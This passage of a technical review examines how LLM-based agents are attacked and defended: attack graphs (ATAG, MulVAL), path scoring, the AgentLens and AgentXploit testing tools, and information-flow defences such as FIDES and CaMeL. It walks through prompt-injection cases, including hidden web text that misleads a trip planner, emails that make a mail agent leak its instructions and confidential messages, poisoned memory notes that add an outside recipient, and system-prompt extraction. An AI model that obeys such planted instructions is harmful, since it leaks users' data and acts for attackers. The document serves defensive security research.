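Network analysts get their vulExists facts from public lists of software flaws. No such list existed for language models, so Gandhi and colleagues started one. Its 44 records cover 37 model versions and come from three papers and the team's own attacks. Each record lists the attack, the model version, the technique, the kinds of tool involved and, where the source reports it, the attack success rate. For example, record 25 describes an attack that plants one malicious file in the document collection of Llama3-Instruct-8B and succeeds 64% of the time. Record 30 describes one of the team's own attacks, which gets GPT-4o-mini to reveal its system prompt, and includes no success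 rate.

The team then wrote three rules for a misinformation attack and six for a data leak, and applied them to two applications whose agents all run on GPT-4o-mini. ATAG also assigns each path a risk score.

The trip planner is a line of three agents. One reads the user's request and picks out the destination, another researches it on the web, and the last writes the itinerary. In the attack, a recommendation for a hostile website gets into the request. The research agent visits the site, finds hidden text that praises a fictitious restaurant, and passes it on, and the itinerary sends the traveller to a place of the attacker's choosing. ATAG derives this in three steps:

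1. The first agent is vulnerable to prompt injection, because it takes the user's input, its model has a recorded weakness to planted links, and it lacks input sanitization.
2. The research agent is vulnerable to "excessive agency", meaning that it goes beyond its task. It receives data from the first agent, has a recorded weakness to malicious outside contacts, and can reach the internet.
3. The itinerary agent is vulnerable to misinformation, because it receives data from the research agent, has a recorded weakness to crafted content, and delivers the result.

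The email responder has an orchestrator that directs four other agents: a fetcher, a categorizer, a prioritizer and a drafter. The attacker sends two emails. The first pressures the categorizer into adding its own instructions and configuration to its output, which the drafter then mails back to the attacker. The second, which looks like an urgent work request, leads the drafter to search the mailbox for confidential messages and reply with their senders, subjects and opening words. ATAG derives six weaknesses:

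| Agent | Weakness | Earlier weaknesses it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Orchestrator | Prompt injection | None |
| Fetcher | Malicious mail fetch | Orchestrator's prompt injection |
| Categorizer | Stressful manipulation | Fetcher's mail fetch |
| Categorizer | Miscategorization | Fetcher's mail fetch |
| Drafter | Instruction leakage | Orchestrator's prompt injection, categorizer's stressful manipulation |
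| Drafter | Data leakage | Orchestrator's prompt injection, categorizer's miscategorization, drafter's instruction leakage |

### Does reproducing two attacks validate the tool?

Gandhi and colleagues overstate their results when they conclude that ATAG captured every vulnerability and path they had demonstrated, "validating its ability to accurately model real-world threat scenarios". They wrote the rules for these two scenarios and then showed that the rules reproduce them. Record 30 even comes from their own attack on the same email responder, so the prediction is based partly on the event it is supposed to predict. The case studies show that MulVAL's language can express a multi-step attack on agents, which was worth showing, but they provide no evidence that ATAG would find an attack its developers didn't already know about.

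The rules are also much narrower than MulVAL's. Together, the nine rules name seven attacks, such as "Stress Inducing" and "Malicious Link Injection", so a new record in the database creates no new path unless its attack is one of the seven or someone writes another rule. Record 25, on poisoning a document collection, is close to the mail assistant's problem, but none of the published rules uses it.

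Such narrow rules can produce misleading cuts. In the email responder, data leakage requires instruction leakage, because the attackers happened to send a scouting email first. An attacker who guessed how the system works could skip that step and send only the second email, so protecting the agents' instructions would not necessarily prevent the theft of mail, although the graph implies that it would. Every derived weakness also depends on the orchestrator's lack of input sanitization, so adding that one guardrail empties the graph. But the hostile text arrives by email through the fetcher and, according to the model's own facts, goes straight to the categorizer, so it might never pass through a filter on the orchestrator's input.

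A path can also be missing because of a missing record or a typing error. If a company runs a model that isn't among the 37 versions, there are no vulExists facts for it and the graph is empty, which is easy to mistake for safety. The published listings contain typing errors. The research agent is "travelResearch" in some facts and "travelRsrch" in others, and MulVAL treats these as two different agents. The email responder's facts list the fetcher and the internet in the opposite order from the rule that uses them. If the listings are entered as printed, both derivations stop after the first step. The published graphs do reach their goals, so the files used to generate them presumably don't contain these errors.

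A proper test would fix the rules and the database first, then model an unfamiliar application, have independent attackers target it and compare the results. Sommestad and Sandström (2015), in *An empirical test of the accuracy of an attack graph analysis tool*, ran such a test on MulVAL itself. They set up 199 machines in eight fictitious organizations and gave the tool the network layout and the output of a commercial vulnerability scanner. Two teams of security specialists then attacked the machines for two days with publicly available tools.

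| MulVAL's prediction of full control | Machines | Taken over by the teams |
|---|---|---|
| Possible | 80 | 6 (8%) |
| Impossible | 119 | 34 (29%) |

The teams took over machines that MulVAL had classed as safe at more than three times the rate of machines whose takeover it had classed as possible. The 74 machines in the "possible" group that the teams didn't take over are weak evidence against the tool, since two teams can easily miss a way in over two days. The 34 "safe" machines that they did take over are much stronger evidence. In each case the scanner had missed the flaw that the attackers used. Adding the missing flaws by hand corrected only seven of these predictions, because for the other 27 MulVAL had also wrongly treated a remote attack as yielding only an ordinary user's rights. With both errors corrected, it predicted all 40 takeovers.

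Sommestad and Sandström see little reason to doubt the logic of such tools when the input is correct. The test networks were unusually out of date and full of old, well-known flaws, which should have made scanning easier. ATAG's input is worse, because it has 44 records instead of a mature scanner and someone has to write the description of the application.

Newer work hasn't closed the gap. *Automating Attack Graph Construction for Agentic Pentesting* (2026) still uses MulVAL's engine and says that adapting the facts and rules to a new field takes substantial engineering work. It leaves the accuracy of automatically generated rules for later study.

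### Where a poisoned memory goes missing

ATAG's treatment of memory matters most for the mail assistant. Its language includes long-term memory only as one of the three channels between agents. Neither case study uses long-term memory, and no published rule depends on which channel a link uses, so changing a link from direct to long-term memory would not change the graph.

ATAG does not model the contents of a channel. An analyst can record that one agent passes data to another through long-term memory, but not that a particular entry is poisoned, which session wrote it, or whether anyone has since deleted it. ATAG as published therefore cannot solve the Wednesday problem, because it has no equivalent of poisoned_note. It also cannot represent the delay in most of the memory attacks that Truong-Le and colleagues catalogued.

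MulVAL's language could express all this. A fact could name the entry and the session that wrote it, and a rule could require a later session to recall it. But the number of possible derivations would then grow with the number of entries times the number of sessions. An analyst could keep that number manageable by grouping entries by origin, for instance by treating all notes derived from documents that outsiders can edit as one entry. This would work only if the agent records where each note came from.

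## How likely is a path in an attack graph, and does it exist in the running agent?

An attack graph can show that Friday's harmful email is possible. A company that has found ten attack paths and has time to close two also needs to know which are likely. People write the graph's facts and rules by hand, so some paths may not exist in the real agent. Researchers have attached numbers to the graph to estimate how likely a path is, and have run the agent to check whether the path exists.

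### Multiplying success rates along a path

Gandhi and colleagues gave ATAG a scoring rule that uses the attack success rates in their database. The score of an attack step is the product of the scores of everything it requires, multiplied by a weight for the step's rule. Where several steps lead to the same condition, ATAG keeps the highest score. A path's score is the score of the attacker's final goal, and ATAG ranks paths by this score.

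Suppose, with a new set of invented rates, that the search returns the outsider's passage in 60% of attempts, the mail assistant saves the planted instruction in 50%, recalls it in 80% and adds the extra recipient in 40%. Leaving the rule weights at 1, the score is:

0.6 × 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.096

This is the true chance of success, even when the steps aren't independent, if each rate is conditional on the step before. The 50%, for example, would cover only attempts in which the search returned the passage. Following the same attempts from storage through recall to action, as Torres and colleagues did, produces rates of this kind.

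A database compiled from separate papers contains averages instead. If 100 planted sentences were each tested on every step separately, the search might find 60 of them, and the assistant might save 50, recall 80 and obey 40. The rate of passing all four steps could then be anywhere from 0 to 0.4. It is 0.4 if every sentence the assistant obeys also passes the other steps, and 0 if the assistant saves only bland sentences and obeys only blunt ones. Multiplying the averages gives 0.096, which assumes that the steps are independent. Even the range assumes that all four averages hold for the mail assistant, which is doubtful if the studies used other agents.

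Repeated attempts raise the risk. If each attempt has a 0.096 probability of success, the probability that at least one of ten independent attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.904¹⁰, or about 64%. With a 0.4 probability per attempt, it is over 99%.

Real attempts are seldom independent, however. In *AgentXploit*, Liang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) ran an attacking program on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated tasks that specifies where hostile text can be placed. The program could revise each attack for up to 50 rounds. It succeeded on 48.0% of the tasks at the start and 79.2% at the end. If each round had been an independent attempt with a 48% chance of success, ten rounds would have raised the success rate to 99.9%. The program still failed on about a fifth of the tasks after every revision, so the 48% is an average over easy and hard targets, and repetition helps mainly against the easy ones.

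ATAG's rule also scores a path too low when the path splits and rejoins. In the email responder, stealing mail requires the orchestrator's prompt injection and two other weaknesses that depend on the same injection. Taken literally, the rule multiplies by the injection's success rate four times, although the graph contains the injection as a single condition. If the injection works half the time, this multiplies the score by a sixteenth instead of a half. Keeping only the highest score where routes meet also makes the result too low, though by less, because an attacker who has two routes can try both.

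Neither of ATAG's case studies includes a worked path score. Calculating one for the email responder would first require the success rate missing from record 30.

### Scoring how easy an attack is

Success rates are hardest to get before the agent is built, which is also when its design is easiest to change. In *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?*, Nagaraja and Bahsi (2026) instead score how easy each step would be. Their example is a healthcare assistant that answers questions from patients and clinicians, reads health records and calls outside tools. They drew an attack-defence tree for each of three attacker goals: interfering with medical procedures, leaking records and blocking access to records. An attack-defence tree is an attack tree with controls attached to the steps they make harder.

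For each basic step, they chose a similar published software flaw and took its exploitability score from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), a standard way to rate such flaws:

E = 8.22 × AV × AC × PR × UI

The factors depend on how remotely an attacker can work (AV), how complex the attack is (AC), what privileges it needs (PR) and whether a user has to take part (UI). A simple remote attack that needs no privileges and no user gets the maximum, 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 3.89. The scores then move up the tree:

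| Node | Meaning | Score |
|---|---|---|
| OR | Any one of the steps is enough | Highest of the steps' scores |
| AND | The attacker needs all of the steps, in any order | Lowest of the steps' scores |
| Ordered AND | The attacker must meet the preconditions before the attack itself | Lower of the two stages' scores |

In an ordered AND, the preconditions also affect the score of the attack itself, which counts as complex unless most of them are simple to meet. The harm done is counted only at the root, where it adds 3.60 to the score for each of the three goals. The easiest path to any of the goals therefore scores 3.60 + 3.89, which CVSS rounds up to 7.5 out of 10.

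If these scores were probabilities, taking the lowest would give the top of the range for the mail assistant, 0.4 instead of 0.096. They are only ratings of ease, though, and their main use is to compare defences. For prompt injection against the healthcare assistant, Nagaraja and Bahsi compared four portfolios:

| Defence portfolio | Preconditions | Attack itself | Path | Final score | Cost level (1–4) |
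|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.89 | 3.89 | 3.89 | 7.5 | – |
| Harden one major precondition | 2.84 | 3.89 | 2.84 | 6.5 | 3 |
| Harden all preconditions | 1.62 | 2.22 | 1.62 | 5.3 | 2–3 |
| Clean and delimit the model's input | 3.89 | 2.22 | 2.22 | 5.9 | 1–3 |
| Harden all preconditions and require human approval | 1.62 | 1.62 | 1.62 | 5.3 | 2–4 |

Human approval of high-impact actions doesn't lower the final score further once all the preconditions are hard to meet, because the final score is the lowest stage score and a different stage already sets it. Nagaraja and Bahsi regard this as an advantage because it helps a company avoid paying twice for the same reduction. But a second barrier does reduce the chance of harm if it stops some of the attacks that get past the first, and the lowest score doesn't reflect that. By the same formulas, human approval and input cleaning together would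 also bring the path down to 1.62 with the preconditions unchanged, but their table doesn't include that combination.

This ranking would be misleading for the mail assistant. In the tree, every prompt injection, including one through a poisoned knowledge base, requires the attacker to first gain control of the channel that carries the user's prompts, for example by stealing a login. Stronger logins and narrower user permissions therefore lower the score of the whole branch. But the outsider who edits the billing document doesn't need the user's login, so the portfolio with the best score for its cost would leave that attack as easy as before.

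The scores also barely distinguish between attacks. Of the 15 main branches in the three trees, 13 score 7.5. Nagaraja and Bahsi explain that they assumed remote, simple attacks throughout and no defences at the start, and advise engineers to look at how much a defence changes the score. That is reasonable advice, but CVSS has no factor for the model, so an assistant that nearly always obeys planted instructions gets the same score as one that almost never does.

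Matsuoka (August 2026) objects to combining the existing studies into a single risk figure. In his analysis, the harm from a compromised agent depends on how likely the malicious instruction is to activate, how much authority the agent has, how reliably it acts, how far the compromise spreads, and whether detection and recovery fail. He does not multiply these factors because the studies behind them used incompatible scales and environments. Among his sources, one experiment on poisoned memory and document stores had a reported success rate above 80%, and in another, on models deliberately trained to leak data, the trigger reportedly worked more than 94% of the time. Multiplying these rates gives about 75%, but that figure would not describe any system that anyone has tested.

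Matsuoka keeps the graph logical and looks for sets of controls that cut every route, so he can't rank routes by likelihood. His objection is strongest against absolute figures. Comparisons are often safer because the probabilities of steps that two paths share cancel out. In the mail assistant, Friday's email requires the same steps as Monday's, plus saving and recalling the note. If the model is equally likely to obey on both days, Friday's email is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 times as likely as Monday's, whatever the chance that the search returns the passage.

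### Testing each path on the running agent

No score can tell whether a path exists. Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTLENS*, describe a tool that builds the graph from the agent's own code and then tries each path. AgentLens works in five steps:

1. It parses the source code and configuration into a graph. The nodes are components such as model interfaces, tools and memory modules, and the arrows are function calls, data flows and control flows.
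2. It attaches possible weaknesses to the nodes. Some come from public databases of software flaws, and an AI coding agent finds others by scanning the code for ten categories of risk.
3. It attaches the agent's guardrails, such as input checks and requests for the user's approval, as constraints on the nodes they protect.
4. It searches for paths from every point where outside content can enter to every operation that could cause harm, and removes duplicates.
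5. For each remaining path, a language model writes a test of up to five turns. AgentLens runs the test on the agent with its guardrails in place and checks for a security violation that the team defined beforehand. Security experts then review the findings.

AgentLens also has a path score, which rises with the severity of the weaknesses and falls with the length of the path. It decides only which paths to test first, so a poor score does no harm when there is time to test them all. Lv and colleagues did test them all, on five widely used programming agents:

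| Agent | Nodes with possible weaknesses | Candidate paths | Confirmed vulnerabilities | Share confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aider | 60 | 19 | 8 | 42% |
| MetaGPT | 83 | 12 | 6 | 50% |
| Goose | 303 | 12 | 12 | 100% |
| Cline | 58 | 16 | 8 | 50% |
| Roo-Code | 31 | 11 | 10 | 91% |
| Total | 535 | 70 | 44 | 62.86% |

Twelve of the 44 have received entries in the public catalogue of software flaws. An audit took about 40 minutes per agent on average.

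The 26 paths without a confirmed vulnerability may still be vulnerable. When Lv and colleagues repeated the tests on Aider five times with the same graph, they confirmed seven vulnerabilities in some runs and eight in others. In another test, AgentLens found 15 of 20 known flaws in OpenClaw, while the same language model without the graph found at most two. The five main agents have no such list of known flaws, so nobody can say how many AgentLens missed in them.

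A confirmed path is also weaker evidence than it sounds, because the tester sometimes plays the user as well as the attacker. In the paper's most detailed case, a project file that the attacker controls names an internal network address. Acting as the user, the tester then asks Aider to fetch that address, and Aider's web tool does so without checking where it leads. This shows that the code allows the request once the user has confirmed it, but not how often an outsider who controls only the file would succeed. Similarly, a test of the mail assistant in which the tester asks for a copy to be sent to the outsider's address would reveal little about the effect of the planted sentence.

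### How do other testing tools compare?

Lv and colleagues compared AgentLens with two earlier tools. Agent Audit analyses an agent's code and configuration without running it. AgentFuzz finds chains of function calls that end in a sink and tries to trigger each with a single message. The table shows how many vulnerabilities manual inspection confirmed for each tool:

| Application | AgentFuzz | Agent Audit | AgentLens |
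|---|---|---|---|
| Langflow | 3 | 0 | 11 |
| Aider | 0 | 3 | 8 |

Both earlier tools reported many candidates that led to no confirmed flaw. In Aider, AgentFuzz listed 171 call chains to 44 sinks. After the team removed chains that fell outside the agent's normal work or gave an attacker no meaningful way in, AgentFuzz generated 30 test messages, none of which reached a sink. In Langflow, Agent Audit's findings included dummy passwords in test files. The comparison covers only two applications, and the developers of one of the tools ran it. AgentFuzz was also at a disadvantage on flaws that take several turns to reach, because it is designed to test only single messages.

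AgentXploit uses two programs. The first reads the code and lists candidate paths. The second attacks the running agent along those paths, and a separate checker decides whether an attack worked. Liang and colleagues tested it on 72 known flaws in 12 open-source projects. They call a path direct if the attacker can reach its starting point through an interface such as a chat box, and indirect if it starts in outside content that the agent reads later, like the mail assistant's billing document. The last column is the product of the two separate rates and is not in the paper.

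| Type of path | Flaws | Path found | Exploited when given the flaw | Found and exploited | Product of the two rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 59 | 74.6% | 91.5% | 59.3% | 68.3% |
| Indirect | 13 | 59.0% | 71.8% | 59.0% | 42.4% |
| All | 72 | 71.8% | 88.0% | 59.3% | 63.2% |

These results allow a rare check on multiplying rates from separate tests. The product is nine percentage points too high for direct paths and almost 17 too low for indirect ones, because it uses 91.5% and 71.8% instead of the rates at which the second program exploited paths that the first had found. In the paper's breakdown of the first run, the second program exploited 35 of those 44 direct paths (80%) and all eight of the indirect ones.

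For direct paths, the separate test was probably too easy, because it supplied a correct description of the flaw. For indirect paths, flaws that are hard to exploit may also have paths that are hard to find, and so drop out at the first stage. With only 13 indirect flaws, one flaw changes the rate by 7.7 points, so the size of the error is only a rough estimate. The stages of an attack can depend on one another in the same way as these stages of an audit.

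Finding the path was the harder part. Of the 29 failures in that first run, 20 occurred because the first program never reported the right path. Dividing the work seemed to help, since OpenAI's coding agent Codex, running alone on the same model as AgentXploit, succeeded on only 38.4% of the flaws, or 46.3% with an equal token budget. Someone still has to separate the real flaws from the false alarms. Liang and colleagues checked all five candidates that AgentXploit reported for one project and found two flaws of the kind they were looking for, one real flaw outside the benchmark, and two false alarms.

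These tools mostly find programming errors, such as a missing check on a file path or a web address. The mail assistant has no such error. Some of AgentLens's findings are closer to the mail assistant's case, including one in Roo-Code where hostile comments in retrieved code influence the agent. But none of the 12 published flaws passes through long-term memory, and a five-turn test may be too short to catch an attack that takes effect only in a later session.

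### Links that depend on the model

On a company network, a firewall either allows a connection or blocks it. In an agent, the model decides which tool to call next, and its decision can change with the wording of the context or from one run to the next. If an analyst draws an arrow for every call the model could make, every source leads to every sink and the graph is useless. Forty tools would have 1,600 arrows and about 2.6 million possible sequences of four calls. Drawing only the calls that appear in ordinary use makes the graph readable but omits the unusual ones that an attacker would try to cause.

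Some researchers replace yes-or-no links with degrees of influence. Abedini, Mavali and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors*, apply the Friedkin–Johnsen model, which social scientists developed for human opinions, to groups of agents that discuss a question over several rounds. Each agent's belief is the probability it gives to each possible answer, and it changes as follows:

new belief = γ × starting belief + (1 − γ) × [α × current belief + (1 − α) × average of neighbours' beliefs]

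γ is the agent's stubbornness, or how strongly it holds to its starting belief, and α is the weight it gives its own current belief relative to its neighbours' beliefs. The average is weighted by how much the agent trusts each neighbour.

Suppose three agents discuss whether an outside address belongs on invoice emails. The attacker controls one, which always gives "yes" a probability of 1. The other two start at 0, have α = 0.5 and trust both of their neighbours equally. If their stubbornness is 0.2, they move to 0.2 after one round and settle at 0.5. They settle at 0.2 if their stubbornness is 0.5, and at 1 if it is 0. Trusting the attacker's agent less also lowers the final value. If it gets only a tenth of the trust they place in their neighbours, and their stubbornness is 0.2, they settle at about 0.17.

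Abedini and colleagues report that the model closely matches discussions between real LLM agents, and that a single agent can take over a group if it is stubborn and persuasive enough. Adding honest agents protects the group but takes more computing power, while making them more stubborn also protects it but makes agreement harder. Their defence lowers trust in suspect agents as the discussion proceeds. The attacker can persuade other agents but cannot inject instructions into them, so the model fits the spread of false information better than the mail assistant's problem. A belief of 0.5 also has to be turned into a decision, because the assistant either sends the email or doesn't.

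Matsuoka applies graded links to whole populations of agents. In his invented example, each compromised networked agent compromises an average of 0.75 other networked agents and 0.40 partly isolated ones before someone removes it. Each compromised partly isolated agent compromises an average of 0.55 networked agents and 0.45 other partly isolated ones. Neither group could sustain an outbreak alone, because each compromised agent compromises fewer than one other agent of its own kind on average. But the compromise also spreads between the groups, so the outbreak grows by a factor of about 1.09 per generation. Weakening all four links reduces that factor to 0.38, and the outbreak dies out. As with success rates, these numbers are hard to measure for a real system.

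### Graphs that go out of date

Changing an agent's model can make a measured success rate out of date. Matsuoka cites a US government evaluation that ran the same tests with hostile instructions on several models. DeepSeek R1-0528 tried to send out login details in 37% of cases, while the average for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 was 4%. If a similar change of model cut the mail assistant's rate of obeying such instructions from 0.4 to 0.04, the chance of at least one success in ten independent attempts would fall from 64% to about 9%. A less resistant model would raise it. AgentLens's tests take 40 minutes per agent, so repeating them after every model change is more practical than waiting for new published rates.

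Tools can also change, even while the agent is in use. Suppose the user connects the mail assistant to a calendar that can send invitations to outsiders. The calendar is a new sink, and a rule that requires approval for unknown email recipients doesn't cover its invitations. It may also be a new source if outsiders can send invitations to the user. One of the flaws in Roo-Code arises this way, through replies from an outside tool server that the attacker controls.

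Adding a tool doesn't remove any paths already found in a logical attack graph, but it invalidates any earlier finding that no path exists, so the analyst has to run the program again. A graph built from the code before release won't include a tool that a user connects later, though a check in the harness can still stop a harmful call to that tool.

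## How does information-flow control keep untrusted data away from risky tools?

Information-flow control can stop the harmful email that an attack graph can only trace back to the shared document. The harness checks the labels on the data before each risky tool call. It doesn't have to recognize an attack or predict whether the model will obey one, but it needs correct labels and correct rules about which labels each tool accepts.

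### Labels, joins and noninterference

Dorothy Denning published the lattice model of information flow in 1976, and Costa and colleagues apply it to agents. A lattice here is a set of labels with an order and a way to combine any two. In the simplest version, an integrity label is trusted or untrusted, and a confidentiality label is public or secret. The order, written ⊑, means "may flow to". Trusted ⊑ untrusted and public ⊑ secret, but neither holds in reverse.

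The join of two labels, written ⊔, is the least restrictive label that both may flow to. If the agent combines a trusted text with an untrusted one, the result is untrusted. A confidentiality label can also be a list of permitted readers, and the join then keeps only the readers on both lists. Suppose the user, the accountant and the supplier may read one document, and only the user and the accountant may read another. Only the user and the accountant may then read a summary of both. For lists of possible writers, the join keeps everyone on either list, since anyone who could write to either document could have affected the summary.

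Labels are used to enforce a property of the whole system, classically noninterference, which Goguen and Meseguer defined in 1982. For confidentiality, two runs that differ only in their secret inputs must produce the same public outputs. For integrity, two runs that differ only in their untrusted inputs must lead to the same trusted actions. The mail assistant would have to send the same emails to the same people whatever the outsider writes in the billing document. LLMs choose their output partly at random, so *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) compares the probabilities of outcomes instead of single outcomes. Its definition also ignores whatever an observer learns from a run that never finishes.

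Few useful systems can satisfy noninterference without exceptions. If the user decides to send invoices to a new auditor, someone has to add the auditor to the list of permitted readers, which is declassification. If the user checks an address that came from a shared document and approves it, the address becomes trusted, which is endorsement. Robust declassification, a common safeguard, allows secrets to be released only when no untrusted data influenced the decision. Garby and colleagues make each endorsement an explicit command in the agent's program so that a reviewer can find them all. They also prove that relaxing the integrity rules this way doesn't weaken the confidentiality guarantee.

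### Labels in the mail assistant's first session

Suppose the user asks for the invoice overview right after the question about payment terms, as in Monday's email in the attack graph. The invoices are in a folder that only the user can edit and only the user and the accountant may read.

| Event | Label of the new content | Label of the whole context afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| User asks about payment terms | Trusted; anyone may read | Trusted; anyone |
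| search_docs returns the billing passage | Untrusted; user, accountant, supplier | Untrusted; user, accountant, supplier |
| User asks for an invoice overview to go to the accountant | Trusted; anyone | Untrusted; user, accountant, supplier |
| search_docs returns the invoices | Trusted; user, accountant | Untrusted; user, accountant |
| Model proposes send_email | Untrusted; user, accountant | Harness checks the call |

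The proposed tool call gets the label of the whole context because nobody can tell which parts the model used. The note the assistant saves gets the same label for the same reason, so it should stay untrusted in later sessions.

Costa and colleagues give two basic policies for the check. The integrity policy permits a consequential call only if it is trusted. The confidentiality policy permits a call to send data only if every recipient is among the permitted readers. For their tests, they combined the two in different ways for different tools. Leaving aside an extra rule about links, the results for the mail assistant would be:

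| Context | Proposed email | Integrity policy | Either policy is enough | Both policies must pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrusted | To the accountant, as the user asked | Blocked | Allowed | Blocked |
| Untrusted | To the accountant, though the user wanted to see a draft | Blocked | Allowed | Blocked |
| Untrusted | To the accountant and the outsider | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |
| Trusted | To a new auditor whom the user named but who isn't a listed reader | Allowed | Allowed | Blocked |

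All three combinations keep the email from reaching the extra recipient. In their tests, Costa and colleagues gave send_email the middle rule, which allows the legitimate email but also the unreviewed draft. The draft is the case of implicit influence. Only the integrity policy can stop it, because the accountant is allowed to see the invoices, but that policy would also block the email the user wanted.

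### How FIDES hides data from its own planner

FIDES, the system that Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, tries to avoid that choice by keeping untrusted text out of the context in the first place. It divides the harness into a planner and a planning loop. The planner looks at the latest message and returns one of three actions: query the model, call a tool, or finish. The planning loop carries out the action and handles the labels:

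1. When it queries the model, it labels the response with the join of the labels on the conversation history and the tool descriptions.
2. Before it calls a tool, it passes the call and its labels to the policy engine. If the policy fails, the tool doesn't run.
3. After a tool runs, it labels the result with the join of the labels on the call, its arguments and any stored data the tool read. Anything the tool wrote gets the same label.

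The basic planner follows the ordinary agent loop, as in the table above, so a single untrusted passage taints the rest of the session. The FIDES planner compares the label of each part of a tool result with the label of the context. If adding a part would make the context's label more restrictive, the planner stores that part in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. The model can use the name as an argument in a later call, and the planner substitutes the real content just before the tool runs. So the call can be trusted even though one of its arguments isn't. A policy for the mail assistant could require a trusted call and a trusted recipient but allow an untrusted body.

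When a task requires interpreting a variable's content, FIDES gives the agent two tools. One puts the content into the context, which then takes on the content's label. The other sends it to a quarantined model, a separate LLM that has no tools, and stores the answer in a new variable. For the question about payment terms, the planner would have the quarantined model read the billing passage and would show the user the answer without reading the passage or the answer itself. The planted sentence might still cause the quarantined model to give the wrong terms, but that model can't call save_note or send_email.

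The planner can also restrict the form of the quarantined model's answer, for instance to yes or no, and FIDES records this form in the label. A yes-or-no answer carries one bit and a choice among eight options carries three, while free text can carry a whole set of instructions. A company can therefore make a limited endorsement by accepting an untrusted yes or no in the context of a consequential call.

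How much this helps depends on the task. Costa and colleagues call a task data-independent if one fixed sequence of tool calls and one final response solve it whatever the data are, and data-dependent otherwise. Forwarding the three newest emails to a colleague is data-independent. So is forwarding a summary of them, although the quarantined model has to write it. Creating a calendar event if one of the emails asks for a meeting is data-dependent, because the planner must learn whether one does. If the quarantined model can answer only yes or no, the planner learns nothing more, and the quarantined model puts the date and participants into a variable. The sender of a hostile email can still cause an event to be created with details they choose, but can't turn the task into a bank transfer.

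### What the guarantee covers

FIDES provides the weaker guarantees of explicit secrecy and safety instead of noninterference. Costa and colleagues argue that noninterference would amount to banning any tool with publicly visible effects once the agent has called a tool that may read secrets. Safety means that the harness stops a run before the first call that breaks a policy. Explicit secrecy concerns the data that tool calls carry. A run satisfies it if the agent's sequence of tool calls would have had the same publicly visible effects even if the secret data had been different.

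The definition doesn't account for whether different secrets would have led to different calls. Suppose the mail assistant checks whether an invoice is overdue and, only if it is, sends the supplier a fixed apology. The email contains no secret text, but the supplier learns that the invoice is overdue. The guarantee also doesn't cover leaks through timing or message length, attacks that change only the wording of an answer, or mistakes the model makes with entirely trusted data.

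Untrusted data can influence the planner in a similar way despite the integrity labels. In one of the paper's examples, the user asks the agent to add a colleague to the Slack channel with the fewest messages. FIDES hides the channel names and the messages in variables, but the planner still sees how many messages each channel returned, and it picks an empty one. Anyone who can post in those channels could change that choice while the context stayed labelled as trusted.

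### The 2025 results on AgentDojo

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo's simulated office, travel, banking and Slack tasks. Without policy checks, 152 attacks succeeded against the basic planner running on GPT-4o, and 21 against FIDES. With checks, none succeeded against either. The benchmark's scorer did record three successes against FIDES, but the researchers dismissed them after reading the logs. The scorer sometimes counts a call as a success even though the policy blocked it.

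AgentDojo has no security labels, so the researchers added them, marking a data field as untrusted if at least one of the benchmark's attacks used it. This guaranteed that the labels were right. The zero therefore shows that the enforcement works when the labels are right, but it is little evidence of how well a company would label its own data.

The checks cost the basic planner about half its completed tasks, and FIDES recovered part of the loss. These are averages over the four environments, without attacks:

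| Model | Basic planner, no checks | Basic planner, checks | FIDES, checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 84.3% | 41.9% | 50.0% |
| o1 | 84.0% | 44.4% | 60.8% |

The paper's headline gains of 8% and 16% are percentage-point differences between the last two columns. Both models are now old, and some failures happened because GPT-4o confused variable names, which a newer model would probably do less often.

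Better models won't remove the other limit. In the banking environment, 56.2% of the tasks are data-independent, and FIDES with o1 completed the same share of all tasks. These tests left out restricted answers, so the full design might do somewhat better. Many of the remaining tasks ask the agent to read a file, such as a bill, and do what it says. FIDES deliberately blocks them because an attacker could put an instruction in a bill from outside. The mail assistant has the same problem whenever the user wants it to follow a company rule in a shared document.

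### CaMeL's plan-first design

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind published a few months before FIDES, goes further in separating the plan from the data. It builds on the Dual LLM pattern that Willison proposed in April 2023, in which a privileged model has the tools and a quarantined model reads the untrusted text. The privileged model handles only references to that text. In CaMeL, the privileged model writes the whole plan as a Python program before the agent reads any outside data. For the invoice email, the program might be:

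```
invoices = search_docs("invoices for this quarter")
overview = ask_quarantined("Summarize these invoices", invoices)
send_email(to=accountant, body=overview)
```

A special interpreter runs the program. The data can decide which existing branch runs but can't add a new one, so the planted sentence can't add a second recipient here. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) calls this property control-flow integrity.

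A fixed plan isn't sufficient if the attacker can change the data that goes into it. For example, if the program asked the quarantined model to find out from the assistant's notes who should get a copy, the attacker's address would arrive as ordinary data. The interpreter therefore attaches capabilities to each value that record where it came from and who may read it, and checks a policy before each tool call. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) summarizes the original results on AgentDojo, where CaMeL stopped nearly all attacks and its task completion was comparable to that of an undefended agent.

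Garby and colleagues report that turning on CaMeL's policy checks halves the number of banking tasks it completes. Without the checks, CaMeL still protects the plan, but not the values that go into it. Their own agent, with its checks always on, completed about as many banking tasks as CaMeL did without checks, and it resisted the attack in all but two of 1,296 attacked runs. The agent runs on an interpreter with a machine-checked proof of noninterference, which neither CaMeL nor FIDES has for arbitrary agent programs.

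They also found that secrets can leak from CaMeL in two places its tracking doesn't cover. The interpreter raises a variable's label only on the branch a program takes, so a skipped assignment can reveal a secret. The interpreter also runs inside a retry loop that carries no labels. Whether the policy blocked an attempt can reveal one bit of a secret, and the loop allows this to happen repeatedly.

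Other papers point to gaps in what CaMeL's policies cover:

- *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) criticizes its trust in the initial prompt. If the user of the mail assistant pasted a supplier's email into a request, the planted text would go straight to the privileged model.
- *CaMeLoT* (2026) objects that the policies judge one call at a time. They can't easily express a rule about a whole run, for example that every approved request must eventually get a reply.

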